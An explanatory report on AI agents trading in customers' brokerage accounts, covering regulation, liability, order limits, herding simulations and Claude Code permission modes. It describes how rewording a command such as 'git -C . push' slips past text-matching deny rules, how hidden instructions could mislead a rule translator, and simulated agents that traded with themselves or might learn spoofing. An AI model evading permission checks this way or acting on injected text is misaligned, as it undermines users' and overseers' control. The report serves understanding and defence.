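Robinhood was one of at least ten retail brokers and trading platforms that connected AI agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports on an industry study that sorted the launches by how much authority they gave the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | See the account and analyse it | An agent used only for research |
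| Human-approved | Draft orders that the customer must approve | Interactive Brokers |
| Autonomous | Trade by itself inside a separate account | Robinhood, if the customer allows it |

Interactive Brokers connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on 1 June and sends every order an agent drafts to a review tab. Public, another broker, built its own agent, which proposes workflows for the customer to approve. At eToro, customers can fund a sub-account for an agent with $200 or more.

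None of the ten launches lets an agent deposit, withdraw or transfer a customer's money. This prevents someone who hijacks an agent from sending the money elsewhere directly, but they could still make the agent buy overpriced shares from an accomplice.

The same product can operate at more than one level. Approvals are on by default for the agents in Robinhood's app, but customers can let the agents trade without them. Interactive Brokers makes approval a condition of the service. The difference resembles that between a soft block, which the user can override, and a hard block.

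It also matters which system asks for approval. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to an outside agent. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another places the order. A careful agent would simulate the order first, show the customer the result, and wait for approval. But if the broker does not enforce that sequence, the customer relies on the agent to ask, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions may also be wrong about when to ask. The review tab at Interactive Brokers belongs to the broker, so an agent cannot skip it by mistake. According to Finder, Robinhood was still introducing trade approvals for outside agents in November, and not every customer had them.

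Customers will be tempted to let agents trade without their approval. Debevoise points out that people may struggle to review an AI's recommendation before other traders using AI act on the same opportunity. A delay of a few hours hardly matters to someone who rebalances a retirement portfolio twice a year, but it matters much more to someone trying to trade on news, whose agent can also lose money fastest.

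### Shoes below $300 and the strongest opportunities

Robinhood suggests that customers could use the card by telling an agent to buy a new release of sneakers in their size whenever the price drops below $300. For the trading account, it suggests having an agent build a portfolio of AI or semiconductor companies, watch for newcomers and for shares that analysts have upgraded, and "rebalance toward the strongest opportunities at a regular cadence". The company's help pages give a third example, in which an agent buys $100 of an invented stock, ROAR, every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day.

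| Parameter | Shoes below $300 | $100 of ROAR after a 2% fall | Strongest opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to buy | Fixed | Fixed | Agent chooses within a theme |
| How much | One pair, presumably | $100 each time | Agent chooses |
| Trigger | Price below $300 | Fall of 2% in a day | "Regular cadence", which the agent may have to define |
| Highest price | Just under $300 | None | None |
| What to sell | Nothing | Nothing | Agent chooses |
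| Total | Open, if "whenever" means every time | Open | Limited only by the account |
| Seller or order type | Agent chooses the shop | Agent chooses the order type | Agent chooses the order type |

Even the shoe instruction has gaps. If a shop charges $285 plus $20 for delivery, the agent has to decide whether delivery counts towards the $300 limit. "Whenever" could mean the first time or every time. The customer also hasn't ruled out a second-hand pair or an unfamiliar seller. But most of these gaps are small, and the customer could close them with one more sentence. After the purchase, anyone could compare the receipt with the instruction to see whether the agent had obeyed.

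The ROAR instruction is close to a conventional trading rule. It sets no limit on total spending, and the customer could have worked out beforehand that if the stock fell by 2% on each of 30 days, the agent would spend $3,000 on a company that had lost nearly half its value.

The third instruction cannot be checked in the same way. Suppose the account holds $10,000, split equally among five companies. One agent takes "strongest" to mean the share that has risen most, and moves all the money into it. Another counts analyst upgrades and raises its holding of the same company from $2,000 to $2,500. If that share then falls by 40%, the first agent loses $4,000 on it and the second loses $1,000. Both agents followed the instruction, in which the customer set a theme and an amount of money and left nearly everything else to the agent.

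Robinhood nevertheless tells customers on its help page that when they use an agent to place orders, "all investment decisions are yours". That is a fair description for the shoes and the ROAR purchases. Under the third instruction, however, it makes customers responsible for decisions they never made. A contract between a broker and its customer may be able to assign responsibility that way, but it does not settle what the law requires of the broker.

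### Who answers for an agent's orders

Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and that customers assume all the risk of the resulting orders. It also says in the same announcement that its support team can look at what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, to help resolve a dispute. These statements are compatible because examining a trade after a complaint is different from supervising every trade, but customers who read only about the support team might expect more protection than they have.

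Although the disclaimer covers the agent, the broker still has duties towards the order. Under the market access rule, the broker must check the order before it reaches an exchange. Brokers must also keep records, supervise their own business, and seek the best reasonably available terms when they carry out a customer's order. These duties don't protect a customer from a foolish purchase. If the account had enough cash, an agent's order to buy $5,000 of shares in a failing company at the market price would normally pass every check.

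A separate duty, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that their recommendations are in the customer's interest. Because it applies to recommendations, Robinhood can argue that it recommended nothing if a customer's outside agent picks a share. Firms that use AI themselves have no "GenAI made me do it" defence, according to Debevoise. A broker whose staff pass on ChatGPT's suggestions is responsible for them.

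The agents in Robinhood's own app fall between these cases. The company selects the models, builds the screens and offers the data services the agent uses. According to 卜, it maintains that hosting an agent is not investment advice, and that an agent's suggestions are like those a customer might get from the internet or a friend. That comparison is weak because Robinhood chooses the model behind the agent, and the agent is connected to the customer's account, which a friend usually is not. The company has a better argument when a customer gives an exact instruction, such as "buy $200 of Ford", because then the agent is only entering an order.

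In May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that, as a general principle, firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. He was speaking for himself and not for the Commission (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). Under that principle, Robinhood would be responsible for an agent in its own app. It is unclear who deployed an outside agent, because one company trained the model, another provided the account and the customer connected them.

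The AI company might need a licence of its own. US law defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and an investment adviser as someone whose business is giving paid advice on securities. Debevoise thinks the developer of a tool designed to place trades for other people could count as a broker, and that a tool giving investment advice could trigger registration as an investment adviser. A company selling a general-purpose model can argue that its customers pay for a model that also writes e-mails, but that argument is weaker if the company markets the model for trading.

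FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns investors about companies that offer auto-trading without registering. In auto-trading, a third party sends instructions directly to an investor's brokerage account for immediate execution. Registered advisers may offer it. An AI agent that chooses shares and sends orders does much the same thing, although the customer can see and change its instructions.

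SEC staff made a potentially useful distinction in April, in a statement on software for trading securities in the form of crypto assets. Baker Botts' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration* explains that a company need not register as a broker if its software only converts details chosen by the user into commands for a blockchain and it meets certain conditions. McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces* notes that this does not cover companies that exercise discretion or route orders. The statement applies only to users who keep their assets in their own digital wallets, so it does not apply to Robinhood's accounts. By analogy, though, the distinction would separate the ROAR instruction, where the customer sets most of the details, from the search for strong opportunities.

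Market manipulation raises the same problem of knowledge that divided the judges in Quoine's case. Spoofing, which Navinder Sarao admitted, depends on intent. Suppose a customer asks an agent to make money, and the agent discovers that placing and withdrawing large orders moves the price in its favour. The customer never thought of spoofing, and the developer knew nothing about the trades. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, doubt that existing precedents on trading algorithms settle such a case. They read Robinhood's terms as suggesting that the user would be responsible even for the agent's violations of the law, but a customer's agreement with a broker doesn't change what a prosecutor has to prove.

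### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Atkins about these arrangements. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), quotes the disclaimers without naming Robinhood and asks 13 questions, with answers due by 31 July. (Some reports count eight signatories.)

The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had approved agent trading or given guidance before it began, and whether it required safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures and logs. They asked whether a broker's duties change when the customer chooses a third party's agent, and when the agent's developer would have to register. They also asked about agents that act on false information or on instructions hidden in what they read, and about agents that trade alike because their developers trained them on similar data.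 Finally, they asked whether the SEC has enough legal authority or needs Congress to act.

Their question about a broker's duties matters most for customers. If the SEC decided that a broker owes fewer duties when a customer chooses an outside agent, brokers would have a reason to limit their involvement with agents and learn as little as possible about them. A broker that tested agents and blocked the worst might then take on more liability than one that admitted them all. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, has a related worry that UK firms could imply approval of a particular agent by supporting it.

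The SEC does not appear to have answered the letter in public. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai written with help from ChatGPT, reports no reply by 13 August. The search behind it covered only public statements, so a private reply is possible. Finder's guide, updated in the autumn, mentions the letter and its deadline but no answer. The signatories belong to the minority party and cannot compel a reply.

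FINRA has published more, but mostly about agents that brokers use in their own work. In a January blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, its executive vice president Greg Ruppert listed risks including that agents may act beyond the user's actual or intended authority and that long chains of reasoning can make their actions difficult to trace. He said firms were starting to explore uses including trade execution, and repeated that FINRA's rules apply whatever the technology. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 had already advised firms to monitor agents' access, decide when a person must be involved, log agents' actions and restrict what they can do, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

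In the report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, a quarter of member firms said they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists the suggested safeguards for agents, including clear authority to shut them down and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

FINRA is suggesting that brokers keep their own agents away from trading systems in the same year that brokers have opened trading to their customers' agents. There is some logic to this, since a broker's internal agent might reach every customer's account, while a customer's agent can trade in only one. But the risks FINRA describes, such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting on invented facts, apply to both, and customers have no compliance department to oversee their agents.

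British regulators face the same gap. Carolan describes a "know your agent" framework, which a paper co-written by the FCA's head of innovation discussed for payments. A firm dealing with an agent would ask whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority is documented, what records exist of its actions and who is liable. With a well-designed payment system, the firm can answer most of these questions before any money moves.

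### Signing the conditions in advance

Robinhood enforces the spending limit on an agent's card, but a customer's other conditions, such as the model and size of a shoe, appear only in the instruction to the agent. The shop receives an ordinary card payment. If the wrong shoes arrive, it may be hard to show whether the customer, the agent or the shop made the mistake.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, passes the conditions along in digitally signed records called mandates. The user signs with a secret key, stored on a phone for instance, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

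The original design uses different mandates depending on whether the user is present. A user who is present approves a single purchase by signing a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price, after the merchant has signed to confirm them. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand, which sets conditions such as the kind of product, a price limit and an expiry date, and includes the agent's restatement of the request in plain language. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

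Suppose a customer signs an intent mandate for one new pair of a named shoe in size 9, for no more than $300 including delivery, valid until 30 June. On 12 June the agent finds a pair for $289. The shop can check that the signature is genuine, the mandate has not expired, the shoe and size match, and the total is within the limit. If the agent asks for size 10, the shop can refuse, and if it sends size 10 anyway, the record shows that the shop made the mistake.

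One shop cannot see what happens at another, so if the agent presents the same mandate to two shops within a second, both purchases can pass and the customer owns two pairs. Preventing the second purchase requires a shared record of used mandates or a check by someone who sees both payments, such as the card issuer. If the customer had also set a $350 limit on the card, the first purchase would leave $61 and the second would fail. Exchanges have the same difficulty with a trader who uses several markets.

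A signature also proves less when the instruction is vaguer. Another of Robinhood's examples asks for "a 5-star rated, durable dog toy for no more than $30". A shop can verify the price and perhaps the rating, but nobody can verify "durable" from the mandate. The signature shows only that the customer used the word, so if the toy broke in a day, the parties would still have to argue about what it meant. A third party could check almost nothing in an instruction to find the strongest opportunities.

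The agent's restatement can partly solve this problem. If it turns "durable" into "made of solid rubber, with a 90-day guarantee", and the customer signs that version, the vague term is gone before the agent spends anything. The same method would work for investments. An agent could propose to hold the ten semiconductor companies with the most analyst upgrades, put no more than 15% in any one of them, and rebalance on the first Monday of each month. The customer would then be approving something close to a fixed rule, and a broker could reject any order that broke it.

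But the restatement only helps if customers read it, and Citigroup's trader approved a $196 billion total without noticing it. A precise mandate can also be wrong. If the agent misread the request and the customer signed without looking, the signature would count against the customer, who might have been in a stronger position with no record at all. Precision also makes the agent somewhat less useful, since customers ask for strong opportunities because they don't know what those will be.

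### Limits of a separate account

For the customer, the separate account is probably the best of Robinhood's controls, because it limits losses even if the agent judges badly, the customer isn't watching or the meaning of an instruction is disputed. If an agent can only buy shares with the cash in the account, a customer who deposits $1,000 can lose at most $1,000. The same is true if the agent buys options, since a buyer can lose no more than the price paid. Losses could exceed the deposit if a broker let agents borrow money or sell shares short.

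The deposit limits the customer's loss only once the whole balance is gone, so an account with $10,000 in it has no automatic stop at a loss of $1,000 or $5,000 unless somebody adds one. The deposit also limits how much the agent can hold, but not how often it trades. Suppose an agent buys and sells with the full balance ten times a day, and each round trip costs 0.1% because the buying price is slightly higher than the selling price. After 20 trading days the account has lost about 18% of its value, even if prices have not moved. Carolan notes that brokers who charge for each transaction may gain from agents that run around the clock. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but market makers pay it for customers' orders, so it also earns more when agents trade more. A daily limit on turnover would protect the customer better than the deposit does.

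The separate account does not protect people outside it. One of Robinhood's sample instructions asks an agent to search the news for "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain" and build a portfolio. If 2,000 customers, or 1% of those with agent accounts, gave that instruction, and their agents read the same articles and each put $1,000 into the same small company, they would together own $2 million of its shares. The company's shares might usually trade at $5 million a day, or about $128,000 every ten minutes. If a worrying article then led all 2,000 agents to sell within ten minutes, they would be trying to sell about 16 times the amount that normally trades in that time.

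If the price falls by 30%, each customer loses about $300, well within the cap. If the company was worth $200 million before the fall, its shareholders together lose $60 million on paper, and some will have stop-loss orders that sell near the bottom. Every order is small, every account has enough money, and none of the 2,000 customers does anything unusual. A fraudster could try to cause the first half of this sequence by planting articles that persuade agents to buy a share the fraudster already owns.

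It is uncertain how alike the agents would be. Chmiel reports that nine of the ten launches named Claude as a model that customers could use, while five named ChatGPT. It is therefore plausible that many agents would run on the same model, but these are counts of launches, not of customers or trades. Customers also have different holdings and give different instructions, and the same model may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Atkins warned in May that errors could spread at alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools, and the House Democrats asked the SEC whether it had studied the danger. Neither offered evidence that errors had spread in this way.

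The sums are also still small relative to the whole market. Robinhood's agent accounts took months to trade $1.6 billion, while Citigroup's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. For now the danger is greatest in small companies' shares, where a few million dollars can move the price. The danger would grow if agents managed more of people's savings. Scheduled instructions could add to it, since many customers might tell their agents to trade when the market opens.

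A broker is in the best position to notice when agents' orders build up in one share, because it knows which accounts belong to agents and can add up their orders. An exchange sees the orders without knowing that agents sent them. An AI company may see what its model recommends to customers of several brokers, but not necessarily whether the resulting orders are executed. Robinhood could start scheduled agents at random times within a half-hour window, which would make little difference to most customers. It could also slow agents' orders in a share once they exceeded, say, 10% of the share's usual trading volume.

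Slowing orders would hurt customers at the back of the queue, who would have to wait while the price fell. Some would learn to sell early, as traders did in China when they feared that the market would close. A limit at one broker would also not cover agents at other brokers, so regulators would need to combine the brokers' figures to see the whole market. The House Democrats' list of possible safeguards includes limits on funding, positions and order size. If applied to each account separately, none of the three would have stopped the 2,000 agents from selling.

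## Experiments with order limits on AI trading agents

In the example of 2,000 agents selling one small company's shares, each order was too small for a broker's checks to catch. Researchers have started to test such checks on AI agents in simulated markets. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic limits on the agents' orders with a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. It tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 short trading sessions.

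### Two tasks and three settings

Each session covered 12 minutes of simulated trading. Once a minute the model received the orders waiting in the market, its own open orders and completed trades, and the reasons for any rejections. It then replied with new orders.

In some sessions the agent had to buy 40 lots as cheaply as possible (a lot is the simulator's unit of trading). In others it acted as a market maker and had to keep its position within 30 lots. In half the sessions, the agent's instructions included the reminder.

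Without order limits, an agent could send any order that kept its total position within a broad bound. The per-order checks rejected any order for more than twice the quantity other traders had waiting at the best price. They also rejected any order that would have put the agent's quotes at a third price on the same side of the market or traded with one of its own waiting orders. The strictest setting added an aggregate limit, which capped the total of the agent's waiting orders on each side at twice the quantity at the best price.

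That quantity was normally ten lots, so both size limits came to 20 lots. Three 10-lot orders at one price would each pass the per-order checks, but the aggregate limit would reject the third. Haiku traded in 1,440 sessions, spread across all three settings. Sonnet traded in the other 240, either without limits or under the strictest setting.

Four surveillance rules then checked the record of each session, three for orders resembling spoofing and one for trades in which the agent was both buyer and seller.

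### Agents that traded with themselves

Neither model set off an alert on the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all of its 40 lots and Haiku bought about 60%. The aggregate limit lowered Haiku's figure by about five percentage points.

All the alerts came from market making, and in each case the agent had traded with itself. Suppose an agent has an order waiting to sell at 101. The price jumps, and a minute later the agent offers to buy at 102 without cancelling the old order, so it buys from itself. It owns what it owned before, but the market records a trade. Deliberate self-trading is a form of manipulation because it makes a market look busier than it is. The alerts don't show whether the self-trading was intentional, and it seems more likely that the agent failed to cancel an old order.

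The table gives the market-making results. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the amounts an agent bought and sold.

| Model | Instructions | Limits | Sessions with self-trading | Average two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
| Haiku | Task only | Per-order and aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
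| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Per-order and aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Per-order and aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Per-order and aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

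Sonnet traded with itself in a third of its sessions that had neither limits nor a reminder. It was the more active trader and tended to quote at several prices, which probably gave it more chances to trade against its own orders.

The limits ended the self-trading but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Most of that loss was probably unrelated to self-trading. Of the 89 orders that the limits rejected, 63 would have put Sonnet's quotes at a third price, 16 would have traded with its own orders, and nine exceeded the aggregate limit. A check that rejected only self-trades would also have ended the self-trading, probably with a smaller loss of fills, but the study did not include one.

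The reminder worked well for Sonnet, with no detectable loss of fills across all sessions. It did more harm than good for Haiku, which rarely traded with itself anyway and lost 2.8 lots, about a fifth of its fills. Haiku also gave at least one unreadable reply in 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, compared with four of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left such sessions out of their paired comparisons, which may have distorted the estimates. Because an instruction that helps one model may only hinder another, a firm should retest its written instructions when it changes models.

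### Why zero alerts were certain

The limits rejected every order that would have traded with one of the agent's own, and the surveillance rule flagged only trades of that kind. With the limits on, the rule would have flagged nothing even if the agent had tried to trade with itself every minute.

The same is true of the aggregate limit and the surveillance rule for large combined orders. The limit kept the total of an agent's waiting orders at or below 2*d*, where *d* is the quantity at the best price, while the rule raised an alert only at 3*d*. A waiting order can only shrink as it trades, so the total could never reach the alert level. In general, if a limit stops orders at *m* × *d* and a surveillance rule starts at *k* × *d*, with *m* less than *k*, the rule cannot raise an alert.

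The orders an agent attempts are a better measure of its compliance than its alert count. Sonnet kept making the same mistake under the limits, with 16 self-trades rejected, even though its alert count was perfect. A broker that looked only at alerts would miss this and might relax the limits for an agent that still depended on them.

An absence of alerts is also inconclusive when there are no order limits, because automated searches in the same study found order patterns that its surveillance rules missed. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design such patterns, it refused in all 240 rounds. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate manipulation, but they tested only one prompt, and a model that refuses to manipulate the market can still trade with itself by accident.

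The sessions were too short to show the full extent to which the limits reduce trading. In a separate test on a conventional market-making program, the strictest setting reduced trading by 14% over 12 minutes but by 75% over an hour. Much of the difference came from a further control that blocks new orders once an account has cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 recent orders. Market makers cancel orders constantly as prices move, so this control repeatedly blocked the program. The AI agents sent orders only 12 times per session, so they had little chance to trigger it.

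### Designs that leave the limits to the model

The law requires brokers to check orders before they reach a market, but most designers of trading agents have added no limits of their own. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), first released in September, reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents that use large language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a stop-loss or a position cap outside the model.

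The code of some designs does not enforce the limits they appear to have. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released program contains neither. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, the model enters a stop-loss in its report, but nothing enforces it. That makes it weaker than the $2 million limit at Knight Capital, which the firm's records at least listed as a limit.

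The published programs are research prototypes, and none of them can send an order to a broker. A company that builds on one could add its own controls. The broker's checks would also apply, but they would not stop an agent from selling everything a customer owns at a bad price.

A limit that depends on the model is also slow. Wang and Saxena found that a typical decision by TradingAgents in its fastest configuration took more than 240 seconds, about as long as the steepest part of the 2010 flash crash. A firm losing money at Knight's average rate would lose about $40 million while its agent decided whether to stop.

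### Limits enforced by proof

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes moving limits outside the model by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The system would treat every trade an agent proposes as a claim that the trade obeys the firm's rules, and would allow the trade only if Lean could verify the claim.

A compliance officer writes a rule in ordinary English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean, and the firm stores the result. When the trading agent proposes a trade, separate software intercepts it, looks up the firm's capital and uses Lean to check the numbers. If the firm has $5 million available, a $450,000 purchase passes and a $600,000 purchase fails. The agent's reasons for a trade are not part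 of the check, so it cannot get a trade approved by arguing for it.

Rashie says such checks could take about five microseconds, but that figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access a computer system. The paper reports no tests of the checks on trades.

The weak point is the translation from English into code. The example rule could be read as a limit on each trade or on the day's total. If Aristotle writes it as a limit on each trade, measured against the morning's capital, the agent can make ten purchases of $450,000 and spend 90% of the money. If the officer meant the day's total, the second purchase should be rejected. Lean would accept either version, because it checks whether a trade satisfies the rule as coded, not whether the code matches what the officer meant.

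Rashie acknowledges this danger and adds that an attacker could exploit it. Hidden instructions in a document might lead Aristotle to label a forbidden action as a permitted one, and Lean would then check the mislabelled action correctly and still approve it. As a defence, Rashie proposes a fixed table that ties each financial term to one symbol in the code. Rashie would also start by running the system alongside human compliance reviewers, without letting it block anything, to see how often the two disagree. The accuracy of the translations will be unknown until somebody runs such a trial.

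Even with a perfect translation, Lean can only use the figures it receives, and Citigroup's software once valued an index at −1 because a data feed had failed. The limit may also be unsuitable. Lean would have confirmed that a 400,000-share order was within Merrill Lynch's cap of 5 million shares. The paper's claim that the method satisfies the market access rule is therefore too strong, since the rule requires suitable limits as well as reliable enforcement.

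Proof adds little for a single cap, because ordinary code can compare $600,000 with $500,000 just as reliably, and brokers' systems already make such checks. Proof is more useful when many rules interact. Amazon used Lean to show that in Cedar a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the system reads them in. A bank with hundreds of overlapping trading restrictions might want the same assurance.

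### When hundreds of agents read the same headline

Each of these limits applies to a single agent or firm. Wang and Saxena also tested what happens when many agents hold the same share, and their results bear on the earlier question of how similar agents would be.

In the first tests, three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, decided what to do with 300 shares in a range of market conditions. When the description included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, their responses differed much more. Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares.

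Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that followed these measured decisions into a simulated market for a single stock priced at $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Without agents, the false report moved the price by only 0.1%. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with 300. Two hundred agents held 60,000 shares in total, yet a conventional program selling twice that many lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered it more because each sold all its shares in a single order and all the orders arrived within about four minutes.

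The next table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The three columns of figures cover the false report, the conventional selling program, and a larger sale that imitates the 2010 crash.

| Setting | False report | Selling program | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents act on news only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
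| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss and cannot add to their holdings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking the news helped only when the problem came from the news. The freeze worked in all three cases because it was triggered by the share price, which reflects everybody's orders, whereas a cap on one account depends only on that account's orders. Software outside the model applied the freeze, so there was no four-minute wait for a decision.

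The results also depended heavily on whether agents kept or sold their shares at the loss limit. In the table, an agent that reached a 3% loss stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this rule with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own 3% threshold. FINRA warns that stop orders can drive a price down, and this risk is greater when hundreds of accounts share one threshold.

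When the DeepSeek agents made decisions faster, at one every minute, the imitation of the 2010 crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the price bands that US exchanges use for large shares never paused trading after the false report. The selling took about four minutes, and the five-minute average at the centre of the band fell along with the price.

Varying how often the agents made decisions reduced crashes, but large groups still caused them. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Different start times alone were not enough, because the agents in the earlier runs had also started at different times and still sold within the same four minutes.

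The freeze also has drawbacks. In a calm hour, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trading could move the price enough to trigger it. It also stops agents that are trying to buy. The simulated market could do without the agents because other traders were always ready to buy below $100, but in May 2010 a similar withdrawal by market makers left some shares with almost no buyers.

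Earlier work cited by Wang and Saxena also suggests herding. One study found that share price predictions from eight language models tended to move together. Another estimated that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In a third, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike. If that last finding holds up, better models will not prevent herding and may increase it.

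### Simulated and real markets

The Bank of England is building a simulation with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to address the same question. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place AI portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to know how AI managers interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make them more or less likely to make the same decision. The project has not yet published results. According to a project poster, the partners will produce a working prototype and a report, and the project's subjects include possible interventions. Breeden suggested one in her June speech, which was to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

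A simulation like this can show how a crash might develop and which control interrupts it, but not how likely the crash is, because that depends on numbers the researchers choose. In Wang and Saxena's market, doubling the strength of the traders who buy below $100 cut the share of runs in which 200 agents caused a crash from 93% to zero. They calculate that causing a crash in a market five times deeper would take 1,500 agents, about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions, and nobody outside the brokers and AI companies knows how many do.

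The buyers in that market also know that the share is worth $100, unlike the traders who withdrew in 2010. In Nandi and colleagues' market, one agent trades against orders that the simulator generates, so other people's strategies are left out. Its prices are also calmer than real share prices, which were two to four times as volatile from minute to minute in their comparison. Neither study tested whether agents might collude, a risk that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England has named, according to Jakubowski.

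Tests that replay real events have a different problem, because the model may remember them. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that Barack Obama had been injured in explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the original message, it sold in 28% of cases, and in most of the others it identified the hoax. When they changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. A test that used only the original message would have greatly overstated Gemini's caution.

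Reports of how well trading agents perform are often weaker still, because many don't state trading costs. An agent that trades constantly can look profitable if those costs are ignored. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies in which agents traded in a test or a live market, and found that only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

Brokers now have data on live trading by AI agents that simulations can't provide. Robinhood's records should show which orders agents sent from more than 150,000 live accounts, which of them its checks rejected, and how often many agents sold the same share within a few minutes. Publishing totals from these records would not reveal any customer's trades, and researchers could use them in place of assumptions.

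## Coding agents and permission prompts

Trading is a small part of what AI agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million agent actions from the company's developer platform, and nearly half were software engineering. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and sometimes connects to live systems. The market access rule does not apply to it, so its developer and user decide what it may do on its own.

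### How a coding agent gets its authority

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tries to run a command, the conventional program around the AI model checks it first. The mode Claude Code is running in determines what happens next, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Mode | Before an action takes effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The program asks about most edits, commands and network connections | The user, each time |
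| Plan | The agent proposes a plan and normally cannot edit code until the user approves it | The user, once per plan |
| Auto | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks riskier actions | The classifier |
| Don't ask | The program refuses anything that would need a prompt | Whoever wrote the rules |
| Bypass | Almost everything runs immediately | The agent |

Users can add rules to any mode. A deny rule is a hard block on matching commands, an ask rule is a soft block that forces a prompt, and an allow rule usually skips the prompt. The program applies deny rules first, so a user who forbids all commands for Amazon's cloud cannot make an exception with a narrower allow rule.

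These rules match the text of a command, so a differently worded command can get past them. A rule against "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. A rule against reading a password file does not stop a Python script from opening it. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends using a sandbox when the restriction must hold. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent words it. Trading controls such as limits on order size rarely have this problem, because every order states its quantity in the same field.

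Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August 2026 and later for other customers. The program first applies the user's rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which by default blocks actions such as changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data elsewhere. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

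The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it does not receive the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

### A hundred minutes of approvals

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day that need approval, and its user spends 30 seconds on each request:

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

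The agent also sits idle until the user responds. A user who spent three seconds on each request would need only ten minutes, but three seconds is hardly enough to work out what a long command will delete.

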